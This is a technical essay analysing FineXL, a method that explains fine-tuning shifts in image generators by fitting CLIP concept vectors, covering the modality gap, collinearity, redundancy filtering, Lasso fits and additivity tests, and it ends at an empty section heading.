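The concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder and the shift vector from its image encoder. CLIP puts image embeddings in one region and text embeddings in another, a separation called the modality gap. Its training brings an image closer to its own caption than to other captions, which is possible even when the two groups stay separate. Bhalla and colleagues found that two images usually have a clearly positive cosine similarity, as do two captions, while an image and a caption have a similarity much closer to zero. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) likewise describes images and texts as lying in two separate cones.

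The gap is large enough to make direct comparisons between images and texts unreliable. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) put images and texts into one search index, then searched for the text that matched a given image or the image that matched a given text. Items of the same kind as the query almost always ranked ahead of the correct answer, and the search scored 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

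Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, Sharma and Saxena found that a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Removing this direction from the embeddings raised the search score to 0.216.

Tokas and colleagues give a simple model of why such an offset need not affect concept vectors. They treat an embedding as the average for its kind plus a part that depends on the content:

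$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{dog, text}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{text}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dog}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{dog, image}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{image}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dog}}$$

Subtracting one embedding from another of the same type removes the offset they share, which is μ_text for texts and μ_image for images. In the example above, the third entry represents the offset and is −1 for every text. Suppose it is 1 for every image, and that an ordinary picture of a dog is at (0.9, 0.2, 1) and a vivid one at (0.9, 0.7, 1). The cosine between the vivid picture and the text "a dog, vivid" is only 0.07. But subtracting the ordinary picture's embedding from the vivid one's gives (0, 0.5, 0), the same concept vector that came from the texts.

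SpLiCE works with single images and single words, so it has no second embedding to subtract. Bhalla and colleagues use mean-centring instead. They estimate the average image embedding from Microsoft COCO and subtract it from each image embedding, subtract the dictionary's average from each word embedding, and scale the results to length 1. Centring first would not help FineXL, because (**a** − **μ**) − (**b** − **μ**) is the same as **a** − **b**.

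If two embeddings differ in length, scaling each to length 1 before subtracting changes their shared offset by different amounts, so part of it remains in the difference. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports a related effect, in which rescaling between two correction steps stopped them from cancelling exactly. When an analysis needs unit-length concept vectors, it is better to subtract the raw embeddings and then scale the result.

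Image and text embeddings remained distinguishable in 21 of Sharma and Saxena's 23 cases after full mean-centring removed the offset between them. Centring also has mixed effects on practical tasks. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, with text prompts suited to the dataset, the change in image classification accuracy ranged from −4.2 points on a set of flower photographs to +4.1 points on satellite images. When Tokas and colleagues centred only the text vectors, without their other correction, CLIP's agreement with the reference measurements fell from 0.409 to 0.371 on faces but rose from 0.272 to 0.331 on everyday scenes.

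### Why the directions can still differ

The model of a shared content part assumes what a user of FineXL most needs to know, which is whether "vivid" moves images and texts in the same direction. A more general model lets each encoder arrange content in its own way. If **x** stands for the content of a scene, then

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{text}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{text}} + T\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{image}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{image}} + M\mathbf{x}$$

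where T and M are matrices. When the content changes by **d**, the texts move by T**d** and the images by M**d**. Subtraction has removed both offsets, but the two movements agree only if T and M treat that change alike. For instance, "vivid" might move texts by (0.8, 0.6) and images by (1, 0). Their cosine is 0.8 no matter how near the two averages lie. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) makes the same point about whole embeddings: even with no distance between the averages, images and their texts may be poorly aligned.

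Liu, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2025), in *AIR*, tested how closely image and text directions agree, using eight image-text encoders and six datasets. For a pair of object categories, they subtracted one category's average image embedding from the other's, did the same with texts such as "a photo of a cat", and computed the cosine distance between the two differences. The distance was 0.285 (a cosine similarity of about 0.72) from Scottish terrier to Bernese mountain dog, and 0.576 (about 0.42) from grey wolf to Bernese mountain dog.

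The wolf is also further from the Bernese mountain dog in CLIP's image space. On every encoder and dataset tested, more distant pairs tended to have larger mismatches. Liu and colleagues suggest that concepts vary smoothly within a small region, whereas a larger step crosses regions that the two encoders distort differently. They studied object categories, so the result may not carry over to adjectives. If it does, vectors built from text will be more reliable for a mild change such as "slightly warmer colours" than for one that turns photographs into woodcuts.

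There is also a theoretical reason to expect partial agreement. Nguyen and colleagues hold the image embeddings fixed and work out where training would place the text embeddings. Under a simplified version of CLIP's training objective, the embedding of "dog" points from the average of all image embeddings towards the average for images captioned "dog", whether they show labradors or corgis. Their analysis covers a tree of object categories and lets every text embedding move independently, which a real text encoder does not allow.

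If adjectives behave similarly, the text vector for "vivid" depends on which images people on the web describe as vivid. If many of those images show flowers or sunsets, the vector may encode some of that subject matter along with strong colour. A fine-tuned model that makes all images vivid, whatever their subject, would then match the vector imperfectly.

### The text-image agreement test

Wang and Gao measured the agreement for the kind of concept that FineXL uses. In principle the test needs an ideal generator, one whose images match their prompts perfectly. They approximated it with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, as follows:

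1. Take a set of prompts from Microsoft COCO.
2. Have the generator draw each prompt with and without the concept.
3. Average the differences between the image embeddings.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between this vector and the concept's text-built vector.

| Encoder | Text-image agreement |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.72 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.69 |
| ALIGN | 0.65 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.63 |

A cosine of 0.72 is an angle of about 44 degrees. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would be almost at right angles, so the text-built vectors clearly carry information about how images change. For an explanation with numerical weights, though, 44 degrees is a lot. Suppose fine-tuning moved the outputs exactly along the image direction for "vivid", and the text-built vector for "vivid" agreed with that direction at 0.72. Even the best possible weight would leave a residual of

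$$\sqrt{1 - 0.72^2} \approx 0.69$$

times the length of the shift. The model changed in one respect and the list contains the right word, yet more than two thirds of the shift's length remains unexplained. A procedure that keeps adding concepts until the residual is small would then give weight to other words, although nothing else had changed.

The result also depends on the generator. CLIP's agreement fell to 0.52 with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the reference and to 0.34 with version 1.4. Wang and Gao argue that newer generators follow prompts more closely, and that an ideal one would give a figure above 0.72. This is plausible, since a generator that half ignores "vivid" produces pairs of images whose differences have little to do with vividness. But we can't tell from three generators how much of the remaining disagreement comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and how much from CLIP, so the figure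 could rise well above 0.72 with a better generator, or it could level off.

The figure of 0.52 measures how the base model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, responds to a word in the prompt. Most of Wang and Gao's experiments fine-tuned that version, but fine-tuning teaches the model from pictures, so the figure does not mean that explanations of the fine-tuned models are that much worse. Wang and Gao generated their synthetic training images with Stable Diffusion 3.5, so 0.72 is the more relevant figure for that dataset. Neither figure is a direct measure for the models they trained on real paintings.

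A single score per encoder also hides differences between concepts. Agreement may be high for "black and white" but low for "dreamlike". The concepts in the final explanation are the ones that matter, and anyone with a good generator can run the test on those few. A useful control is to also compare the text vector for "vivid" with the image vectors for the other concepts. If it matches "colourful" or "glossy" nearly as well as it matches "vivid", the test has not shown that the word picks out the right change.

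### Building concept vectors from images

The test already produces a concept vector from images, and this vector could replace the one built from text. Wang and Gao describe such a vector for "vibrant" as the average embedding of vibrant images minus that of non-vibrant ones. Because the shift vector also comes from images, the modality gap and the mismatch between encoders would no longer matter.

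Generating the images takes the most time. With 100 prompts and 30 candidate concepts, the method needs 100 images without any concept and 3,000 with one. At the speed Sarfaty and colleagues reported for their comparison of adapters, that would take about five hours on one graphics processor. Testing all 15,000 entries in SpLiCE's dictionary would take more than three months. A text encoder can process the same prompts far faster.

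Vectors built from images also reflect the biases of the generator that made the images. If the generator adds a sunset whenever a prompt contains "vivid", the vector for "vivid" will include sunsets. An advantage of using the base model as the generator is that the weights then compare fine-tuning with prompting. A weight of 1 on "vivid" means that fine-tuning moved the images as far in that direction as adding the word to the base model's prompts would. But if the base model is an older one that responds weakly to such words, the vector may consist mostly of side effects.

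Using existing images avoids the generator but causes other problems. Vivid photographs and dull ones usually show different things, so the difference between them mixes vividness with subject matter. Tokas and colleagues also point out that a concept vector depends on which images are chosen, both with and without the concept. The labels may also be wrong. When Tokas and colleagues inspected a widely used set of images for 170 concepts, they discarded 27 of the concepts, including "beak", "clock" and "mouth", because of incorrect labels.

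A reasonable compromise is to screen a long list of candidates with text-built vectors, then generate images for the five or ten concepts with the largest weights and repeat the fit with vectors built from those images. If "abstract" had a large weight with the text-built vectors and almost none with the image-built ones, the first weight probably came from the mismatch between the encoders, and the researcher should look at the pictures to decide whether the word belongs in the explanation.

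## Fitting the weights

Once the shift vector and the concept vectors exist, what remains is to work out how much of each concept the shift contains. FineXL uses least squares, which picks the weights that leave the shortest residual:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \lVert \mathbf{s} - C\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

The columns of the matrix C are the concept vectors, and **w** is the list of weights. If no concept vector is an exact combination of the others, there is one best answer, and it satisfies

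$$C^{\top}C\,\mathbf{w} = C^{\top}\mathbf{s}$$

The right side holds the dot product of the shift with each concept. CᵀC holds the dot products of the concepts with one another, which correct the weights for overlap between concepts.

### Overlapping concepts

A simpler method skips that correction and compares the shift with one concept at a time. The dot product of the shift and a concept vector of length 1 is the projection, which is the best weight if that concept is the only one in the list.

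Suppose "vivid" is (1, 0, 0), "abstract" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the shift is (0.8, 0.4, 0.2). The two concept vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, so they overlap a good deal.

| Method | Weight on "vivid" | Weight on "abstract" | Weighted sum | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate projections | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.28, 0.64, 0) | 0.57 |
| Least squares | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4, 0) | 0.20 |

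Projection weights count the overlap between the two concepts twice, so the weighted sum of the concepts overshoots the shift. Least squares reproduces the shift's first two entries exactly but can't fit the third, where both concept vectors are zero, so the residual is (0, 0, 0.2). This residual is 22% of the shift's length of 0.92 but 5% of its squared length, so it matters which figure a paper reports.

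A concept's least-squares weight depends on which other concepts are in the list. For example, "vivid" would have a weight of 0.8 on its own but 0.5 once "abstract" is added, even though the images are the same. Anyone comparing how vivid two fine-tuned models are should therefore fit both with the same concepts.

### Near-synonyms

Suppose we replace "abstract" with "vibrant", a near-synonym of "vivid". Its vector is (0.995, 0.1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.995 with the vector for "vivid". The best weights become about −3.2 for "vivid" and 4.0 for "vibrant". The residual is still 0.2, because the new pair of vectors spans the same plane as the old one. Taken literally, these weights mean that the pictures became far less vivid and far more vibrant.

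The large weights come from the shift's second entry, 0.4. "Vivid" is 0 in that entry and "vibrant" is only 0.1, so the fit has to use about four times "vibrant" to reach 0.4, and then a large negative amount of "vivid" to cancel the excess in the first entry. This problem, called collinearity, also makes the weights sensitive to measurement error. If an error changed the 0.4 to 0.3, the weights would change by about 1 each, to −2.2 for "vivid" and 3.0 for "vibrant". If the fit used "vivid" and "abstract" instead, the same error would change the weights by about 0.1.

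If the noise in the shift is equally large in every direction, overlap multiplies the variance of a concept's weight by

$$\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

where R² is the share of the concept vector's squared length that the other concepts can reproduce. For "vivid" and "abstract" R² is 0.36 and the factor is 1.6. For "vivid" and "vibrant" the factor is about 100.

The two weights add up to about 0.8 with or without the error, so the fit still shows how far the pictures moved in the direction that the synonyms share. Ridge regression can make the individual weights readable by adding a penalty on their squares. With a penalty of 0.1, it gives 0.22 for "vivid" and 0.56 for "vibrant". The more common solution is to remove one of the synonyms before fitting, as FineXL tries to do.

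### FineXL's procedure

FineXL builds its list of concepts one at a time:

1. Take the next candidate from the vision-language model's pooled proposals.
2. Compute its cosine with each concept already in the list, and add up these cosines.
3. If the total is below a threshold, keep the candidate. Otherwise discard it.
4. After keeping a candidate, refit all the weights by least squares.
5. Stop when the residual falls below a second threshold, or when no candidates are left.

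The redundancy filter in steps 2 and 3 works for a simple pair of synonyms. If "vivid" is in the list and "vibrant" comes next, their cosine of 0.995 should keep "vibrant" out. But Wang and Gao sum the signed cosines, so a candidate with a cosine of +0.5 to one concept and −0.5 to another gets a total of zero.

The filter can even keep a candidate that is an exact combination of concepts already in the list. Suppose the list contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the candidate is (0.71, −0.71, 0). Its cosines with them are 0.71 and −0.71, which sum to zero, so the filter keeps it. With all three in the list, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. The filter also keeps a candidate that points almost exactly opposite to one concept, since a total of −0.95 is below any positive threshold.

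Long lists cause the reverse problem. If a candidate has a cosine of only 0.03 to each of 32 concepts, its cosines add up to 0.96, about the same total as for a near-duplicate of the only concept in a list of one. But if the 32 concepts are roughly at right angles to each other, together they reproduce only about 3% of the candidate's squared length, and adding the candidate would not harm the fit.

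R² avoids both mistakes. It is the fraction of the candidate's squared length that the concepts already in the list reproduce when fitted to it by least squares. The exact combination above would score 1, the harmless candidate 0.03 and "vibrant" 0.99. Rejecting candidates above 0.8, for example, would keep the variance of a new concept's weight to at most five times what it would be if the concept didn't overlap with the others.

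The result also depends on the order of the candidates, because FineXL accepts or rejects each one as it comes instead of first ranking them by how much of the shift they explain. If "bright" comes before "vivid" and the two overlap, FineXL keeps "bright" and rejects "vivid", even if "vivid" fits better. Two similar fine-tuned models could therefore get different words. An irrelevant early candidate also stays in the list, usually with a small weight. Orthogonal matching pursuit, an alternative from signal processing, picks the concept whose direction best matches the current residual at each step, then refits all the weights. It usually reaches the same residual with fewer concepts, and its choice between synonyms doesn't depend on the order of the candidates.

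The printed algorithm has two problems of scale. The first is that it computes each concept vector as a sum instead of an average, which makes every weight too small. This is easy to miss because the filter uses cosines, which ignore length, and least squares adjusts the weights to leave the residual unchanged. Wang and Gao report a weight of 0.90 for "mustache" in an experiment on faces. That would be implausibly large with summed vectors, so their code probably averages or rescales them.

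The other problem is that the stopping rule is inconsistent. The algorithm compares the length of the residual with the threshold, but the appendix defines the threshold as a fraction of the shift's length. Only the fraction makes sense for models that have changed by different amounts. With a fixed limit of 0.2, a shift of length 0.15 would satisfy the rule after the first concept, whatever that concept was.

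### Should distinct concepts be orthogonal?

Near-duplicate vectors make the weights unstable, which is reason enough to remove them. Wang and Gao give the further reason that vectors for distinct concepts should be orthogonal in a space where the linear representation hypothesis holds, citing *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023). That paper does not support the claim for ordinary cosine similarity.

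Park and colleagues study language models that predict the next word. Such a model represents the text so far by a vector **λ** and each possible next word by a vector **γ**, and the probability of a word depends on the dot product of the two. Now multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse of its transpose. All the dot products between contexts and words stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the angles between the word vectors change. For example,

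$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

leaves (1, 0) where it is and sends (0, 1) to (0.75, 1). Two directions that were at right angles now have a cosine of 0.6. Since training rewards only the predictions, it gives no reason to prefer one version over the other, and the ordinary angle between two concepts need not mean anything.

Park and colleagues respond by choosing a different inner product (a rule for computing dot products, and so lengths and angles). They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Changing English to French is separable from changing male to female, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but not from changing English to Russian. They define a "causal inner product" as any inner product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

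To find such a product, they assume that the value of one concept in a randomly chosen word carries no information about the value of a separable one. This narrows the choice to a family of products, from which they take the simplest:

$$\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}\rangle_C = \mathbf{a}^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\boldsymbol{\gamma})^{-1}\,\mathbf{b}$$

Cov(**γ**) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Its inverse shrinks directions in which the word vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. With this product, most pairs of 27 concepts in the language model LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms or pairs of languages.

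Two other papers support this. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that under its version of the linear representation hypothesis, different features can have almost the same direction. They have to be nearly orthogonal only if the vectors that write and read them have lengths close to 1. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that ordinary angles between the representations of different entities were systematically biased, and that using another inner product largely removed the bias. In contrast, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product as well, although training doesn't guarantee this.

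Ordinary cosines are somewhat easier to justify for CLIP than for a language model. CLIP is trained to compare images with texts by cosine, so a transformation like A, which changes the lengths of the embeddings, would generally change the training score. The ordinary angle between an image and a text is therefore meaningful. But "vivid" and "abstract" need not be at right angles, and if vivid pictures on the web are often abstract, there is good reason to expect them to overlap.

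Wang and Gao measured the cosines between concept vectors and found 0.02 for EVA-CLIP, 0.03 for CLIP and 0.05 for both ALIGN and OpenCLIP. Random directions have similarly low cosines. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that the cosine of two random vectors with d entries has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.044 for the 512 entries of a common version of CLIP. The same post repeated related experiments by Park and colleagues with made-up categories ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and so on) and with joy and sadness, and found that these were about as orthogonal as real categories of animals. Lee and colleagues likewise conclude that such results weakened the earlier evidence.

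An average cosine of 0.03 is good for fitting weights, whatever the reason for the low overlap, but it can hide exceptions. A list of 33 concepts has 528 pairs, so ten pairs of near-synonyms with cosines of 0.95 would add only 0.018 to the average. Positive and negative cosines may also have cancelled, and Wang and Gao do not specify whether the concepts had already been through the filter. Checking R² for each concept in the final list would show whether overlap is a problem in a particular explanation.

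### How small the residual should be

Wang and Gao ran FineXL with eight stopping thresholds on models fine-tuned towards the synthetic styles. The threshold and the residual are fractions of the shift's length. The last column shows the average error in ranking ten versions of a model, each trained for a different number of steps.

| Threshold | Concepts needed | Residual reached | Ranking error (levels) |
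|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.541 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.428 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.383 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 0.280 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 0.192 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 0.098 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | never reached | 0.093 | – |
| 0.02 | never reached | 0.094 | – |

They chose 0.2 as the default. A list of 33 concepts is long for an explanation meant for people. Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which users best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts, and recommend 10 to 30 for SpLiCE. Wang and Gao leave concepts with small weights out of their charts, so readers see fewer concepts than the fit used.

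The fit is much better than chance. In a space of 512 dimensions, 33 random directions would on average reproduce 33/512 of the shift's squared length, or 6%, and leave a residual of 0.97. FineXL's 33 concepts leave 0.19, which would take about 490 random directions to match. The proposed words are therefore related to the shift. A harder comparison would use 33 adjectives that describe images but have no connection to this particular fine-tune, because all such adjectives may lie in the part of the space where style changes happen.

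It is less clear what the later concepts contribute. Going from 19 concepts to 68 cut the residual from 0.28 to 0.10 but left the ranking error at 0.7. Even with five concepts, the ranking error was 1.1. Ranking the models by training steps needs only one weight that grows steadily, so the unchanged ranking error doesn't prove that the extra concepts are wrong, but the study has no evidence to support them.

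FineXL's residual, 19% of the shift's length, is suspiciously low. CLIP's text-image agreement is 0.72, so the right word alone would leave 69% of the length of a one-concept shift unexplained. In terms of squared length, the right word would account for 52% of such a shift, and other words would have to supply another 44% to bring the residual down to 19% of the length.

Least squares can fit the output shift closely and still give the wrong explanation. Suppose the text vector for "vivid" is (1, 0, 0), but images that become more vivid move along (0.72, 0.69, 0). If the text vector for "glossy" is (0, 1, 0), least squares gives 0.72 to "vivid" and 0.69 to "glossy" and leaves almost no residual. The weight on "glossy" is misleading because the images are no glossier than vivid images always are.

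A single adjective doesn't fully describe the synthetic styles. A cartoon style may well involve flat colours, outlines and simple shapes, in which case several words deserve a weight. The threshold study can't separate these real aspects from words that only compensate for the mismatch between text and image directions. A control experiment could do so by generating images from the base model with and without "vivid" in the prompt, treating the average difference as if it were a shift from fine-tuning, and running the whole procedure on it. Ideally the result would be "vivid" with a weight near 1 and little else. Any other word with a large weight is either a side effect of prompting for "vivid" or a product of the mismatch, which is a reason to distrust that word when it appears with "vivid" in the explanation of a fine-tuned model.

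A residual can always reach zero with enough linearly independent vectors, so the floor at about 0.09 must come from the words that the vision-language model proposed and the filter accepted. The filter may contribute to the floor because it rejects more candidates as the list grows and small positive cosines add up. Wang and Gao instead attribute the floor to components of the embedding space that no number of concepts can reproduce. The error bound that Zhao and colleagues proved for fixed lists also applies here.

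Random error in the shift itself sets another limit. The part of this error at right angles to the true shift has a relative length of roughly

$$\sqrt{2 \times \text{cosine distance}}$$

With 200 prompts, the cosine distances that Wang and Gao measured correspond to errors of 9% of the shift's length on the style transfer data and 20% on WikiArt. On WikiArt, FineXL's default threshold of 0.2 is therefore about as large as this error, and concepts added to get below it would mostly fit chance differences between pictures.

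A stopping rule based on new data would take this into account. One can fit the weights on half of the prompts, use them to predict the shift measured on the other half, and keep adding concepts only as long as the prediction improves. This guards against fitting noise, but not against words like "glossy" in the example above, because the mismatch between the encoders is the same in both halves.

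### Sparse and non-negative fits

SpLiCE, which describes single images with a dictionary of 15,000 words, can't use plain least squares. With more words than dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce any embedding exactly. Bhalla and colleagues use the Lasso, which adds a penalty on the total size of the weights, and they also forbid negative ones:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w} \ge 0}\ \lVert C\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{z}\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

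Here **z** is the centred embedding of an image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which makes most weights exactly zero. If the concept vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, each weight is the projection of **z** onto its concept vector minus λ, or zero if that is negative. Values of λ around 0.2 to 0.3 left 5 to 20 words with nonzero weights per image.

These two changes deal well with synonyms. In the example with "vivid" and "vibrant", requiring non-negative weights alone changes the weights from −3.2 and 4.0 to 0 and 0.84. The residual grows from 22% to 41% of the shift's length, but a reader would correctly learn that the pictures became more vibrant. The choice between the synonyms is close to arbitrary, since a slightly different shift could give all the weight to "vivid".

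The penalty makes the weights too small. With "vivid" and "abstract" and a λ of 0.2, the Lasso gives each word a weight of 0.375, where least squares gave 0.5. Bhalla and colleagues also found that their reconstructions were too short, and they rescale them to length 1. That is harmless for a single image, whose embedding has length 1. But the length of a shift measures the amount of change, which rescaling would erase, so it is better to use the Lasso to choose the words and then refit their weights by least squares.

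Scaling the concept vectors to equal length matters more for the Lasso than for least squares. A longer vector needs a smaller weight to produce the same movement, so it incurs a smaller penalty. Without rescaling, the Lasso would favour words that move text embeddings a long way.

Bhalla and colleagues forbid negative weights partly because antonyms are not opposites in CLIP's embedding space. Across 71 pairs, the average cosine between a word and its antonym was 0.72, or 0.14 after centring, whereas true opposites would have a cosine of −1. Putting "not" in front of a word hardly changed its embedding, with an average cosine between the two of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after. Allowing negative weights made the reconstructions slightly more accurate, but the words matched human captions less well because many of those with negative weights named things that were not in the picture.

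An image cannot contain less than no vividness, but a fine-tuned model can make images less vivid than the base model did. A negative weight on "vivid" describes that shift naturally. If negative weights are forbidden and the list contains "dull", the fit has to use "dull" instead, which may not work. Suppose the vectors for "vivid" and "dull" had a cosine of 0.14, like the centred antonyms, and the shift pointed exactly away from "vivid". The shift's cosine with "dull" would be −0.14, so "dull" would get a weight of zero and the explanation would be empty.

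FineXL allows negative weights, which are suitable for describing shifts as long as the concept list contains no near-synonyms, since those could produce negative weights artificially. Without near-synonyms, a negative weight on "vivid" means that the images moved away from what the word adds to a prompt. They may not look duller, so that description should be checked against the images.

### Poor reconstruction with good semantics

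SpLiCE is also evidence that the size of the residual is an unreliable guide to the quality of the words. Bhalla and colleagues compared their dictionary with 15,000 random vectors. Reconstructions from real words were often no closer to the original embeddings, by cosine similarity, than those from random vectors, but they worked far better for recognising what was in the images. With 20 to 35 words per image, their classification accuracy on the scene dataset SUN397 was 66%, compared with 67% for the full embeddings. On VOC 2007, a set of photographs of common objects, it was 83%, compared with 92%.

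They suggest that CLIP embeddings contain both the meaning of an image and other information, such as incidental details of lighting or camera position, that words don't capture and classification doesn't need. If so, part of the residual of a shift may be similarly harmless. But for a change of style, the lighting may be what changed.

Later results cast doubt on how well SpLiCE preserves meaning. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) ran SpLiCE with its default settings on an older CLIP encoder. A combined accuracy score fell from 0.693 for CLIP to 0.389 for SpLiCE on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and from 0.474 to 0.070 on a dataset of bird species. Bhalla and colleagues had already noticed that this encoder did much worse than their main one, and a dictionary of one- and two-word phrases is poorly suited to bird species.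 How much meaning SpLiCE preserves evidently depends on the encoder and on whether the dictionary has words for the distinctions that matter.

The method of Ozdemir and colleagues learns one direction per concept, and a setting controls the balance between staying close to the concept's text embedding and reproducing CLIP's classifications. Raising this setting from 1 to 100 for a closer fit improved the combined score only from 0.682 to 0.692, and unrelated concepts began to appear among the top ones for an image. FineXL keeps its concept vectors fixed, so the mechanism differs, but pursuing the last small gains in fit may bring in unrelated concepts there too.

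### Decomposing before or after averaging

FineXL averages the differences between images first and then decomposes the average. One could also decompose the difference for each prompt and average the weights. With least squares the order makes no difference. The solution is the shift multiplied by a fixed matrix,

$$\mathbf{w} = (C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}\mathbf{s}$$

and multiplying an average by a matrix gives the same result as averaging the products. For example, the shift (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) could be the average of (1.2, 0.4, 0) for one prompt and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) for another. Fitting them separately gives weights for "vivid" and "abstract" of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5), which average to (0.5, 0.5) as before. The separate fits cost almost nothing extra, and they reveal that the change in "abstract" was the same for both prompts while the change in "vivid" was not. Ridge regression has the same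 property.

The Lasso can give different weights depending on whether we fit each prompt separately and average the results, or fit the average movement. Suppose one prompt's images move by 0.6 along "vivid" and another's by −0.4, so the average movement is 0.1. With non-negative weights and a λ of 0.2, fitting the prompts separately gives weights of 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. This is too high because the movement in the negative direction is counted as zero. Fitting the average gives a weight of 0 because 0.1 is smaller than the penalty, so the change is missed.

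Sparse autoencoders behave similarly, because they set activations below a certain level to zero. Encoding the average embedding therefore gives different activations from encoding each embedding and averaging the results, and small changes can be lost or kept depending on whether averaging comes before or after encoding.

The Lasso therefore calls for decomposing every image first and then subtracting the models' average weights, as in the comparison with sparse autoencoders described earlier. The explanation can then include decreases, even though SpLiCE does not allow negative weights for single images.

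Bhalla and colleagues did something similar with collections of photographs. They decomposed each picture of a car from the model years 1991 to 2012 and averaged the weights for each year. The average weights on "convertible" and "yellow" roughly tracked the actual shares of convertibles and yellow cars. They warn that these weights have no meaningful unit, so a rise in "yellow" shows that yellow cars became more common but not by how much. In a set of bird photographs with deliberately unbalanced backgrounds, the average weight on "bamboo" in the training images was 0.0196 for land birds and 0.0007 for water birds. In the more balanced validation images, the averages were 0.010 and 0.008.

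## Testing whether concept vectors are additive

The central equation relies on additivity, which Wang and Gao test with text. For a pair such as "vivid" and "abstract", they build three concept vectors from the same prompts, one for each word and one for the phrase "vivid and abstract". They then find the two weights that bring the separate vectors closest to the joint one,

$$f(\text{vivid and abstract}) \approx w_1 f(\text{vivid}) + w_2 f(\text{abstract})$$

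and report the cosine between the two sides.

| Encoder | Cosine | Squared length left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 0.81 | 34% |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 38% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.73 | 47% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.72 | 48% |

The last column is 1 minus the squared cosine. For CLIP, the leftover is 61% of the joint vector's length, about three times FineXL's default threshold of 0.2. FineXL would therefore keep adding words after "vivid" and "abstract" even if a model's images had shifted exactly along the joint vector.

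As with text-image agreement, a single number per encoder can hide large differences between concepts. Also, the shift vector is made from images, but all three vectors in the test come from the text encoder, so the test does not show whether changes in images add up.

### Free weights and fixed weights

Strict additivity fixes both weights at 1. Allowing any weights, as Wang and Gao do, makes the test much easier to pass. The table shows four possible joint vectors when "vivid" is (1, 0, 0) and "abstract" is (0, 1, 0). The last column is the distance between the joint vector and the plain sum, divided by the joint vector's length.

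| Joint vector | Best weights | Cosine of best fit | Error of plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0% |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.86 | 77% |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, the word "abstract" has no effect on the encoder's output, yet the test with free weights still gives a perfect cosine. Cosines should therefore always be reported with their weights. The plain sum's cosine can't replace its error either, because cosines don't depend on length. In the second row, for example, the plain sum also has a cosine of 0.86.

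Free weights are enough if an explanation only has to name the right concepts, but measuring how much of each concept is present requires something closer to the strict version. With the joint vector (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), a model that made its pictures fully vivid and fully abstract would get a weight of 0.6 on "vivid", while a model that made them fully vivid but not abstract would get 1. A user would wrongly conclude that the second model's pictures were more vivid. However, a weight of 0.6 in the text test does not prove that the encoder is at fault, because people may use "vivid and abstract" for pictures that are less vivid than those they would just call "vivid".

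The leftover of the strict test has a simple form. Let **e**₀ be the average embedding of the plain prompts, and let the other three averages come from the prompts with "vivid", with "abstract" and with both. Each concept vector is a difference from **e**₀, so

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{vivid}) - f(\text{abstract}) = \mathbf{e}_{\text{both}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{vivid}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{abstract}} + \mathbf{e}_0$$

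In *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (2024), Trager, Achille and colleagues call a quarter of this vector the interaction component. It is zero exactly when the four points form a parallelogram, as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" roughly do in word embeddings. For the component to be zero, adding "vivid" must move an already abstract prompt as far, and in the same direction, as a plain one.

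Interactions matter less when the changes are mild. If the encoder responds smoothly, halving both changes in a pair roughly halves their separate vectors but cuts the interaction to a quarter. Interactions matter more as the number of concepts grows, because every pair can have its own. Suppose nine concept vectors at full strength each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the 36 pairs have interactions of length 0.5, also at right angles to one another. The sum of the concept vectors then has length 3, and so does the sum of the interactions. A good result on pairs is therefore weak support for an explanation with as many as 33 concepts.

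### What a chance result looks like

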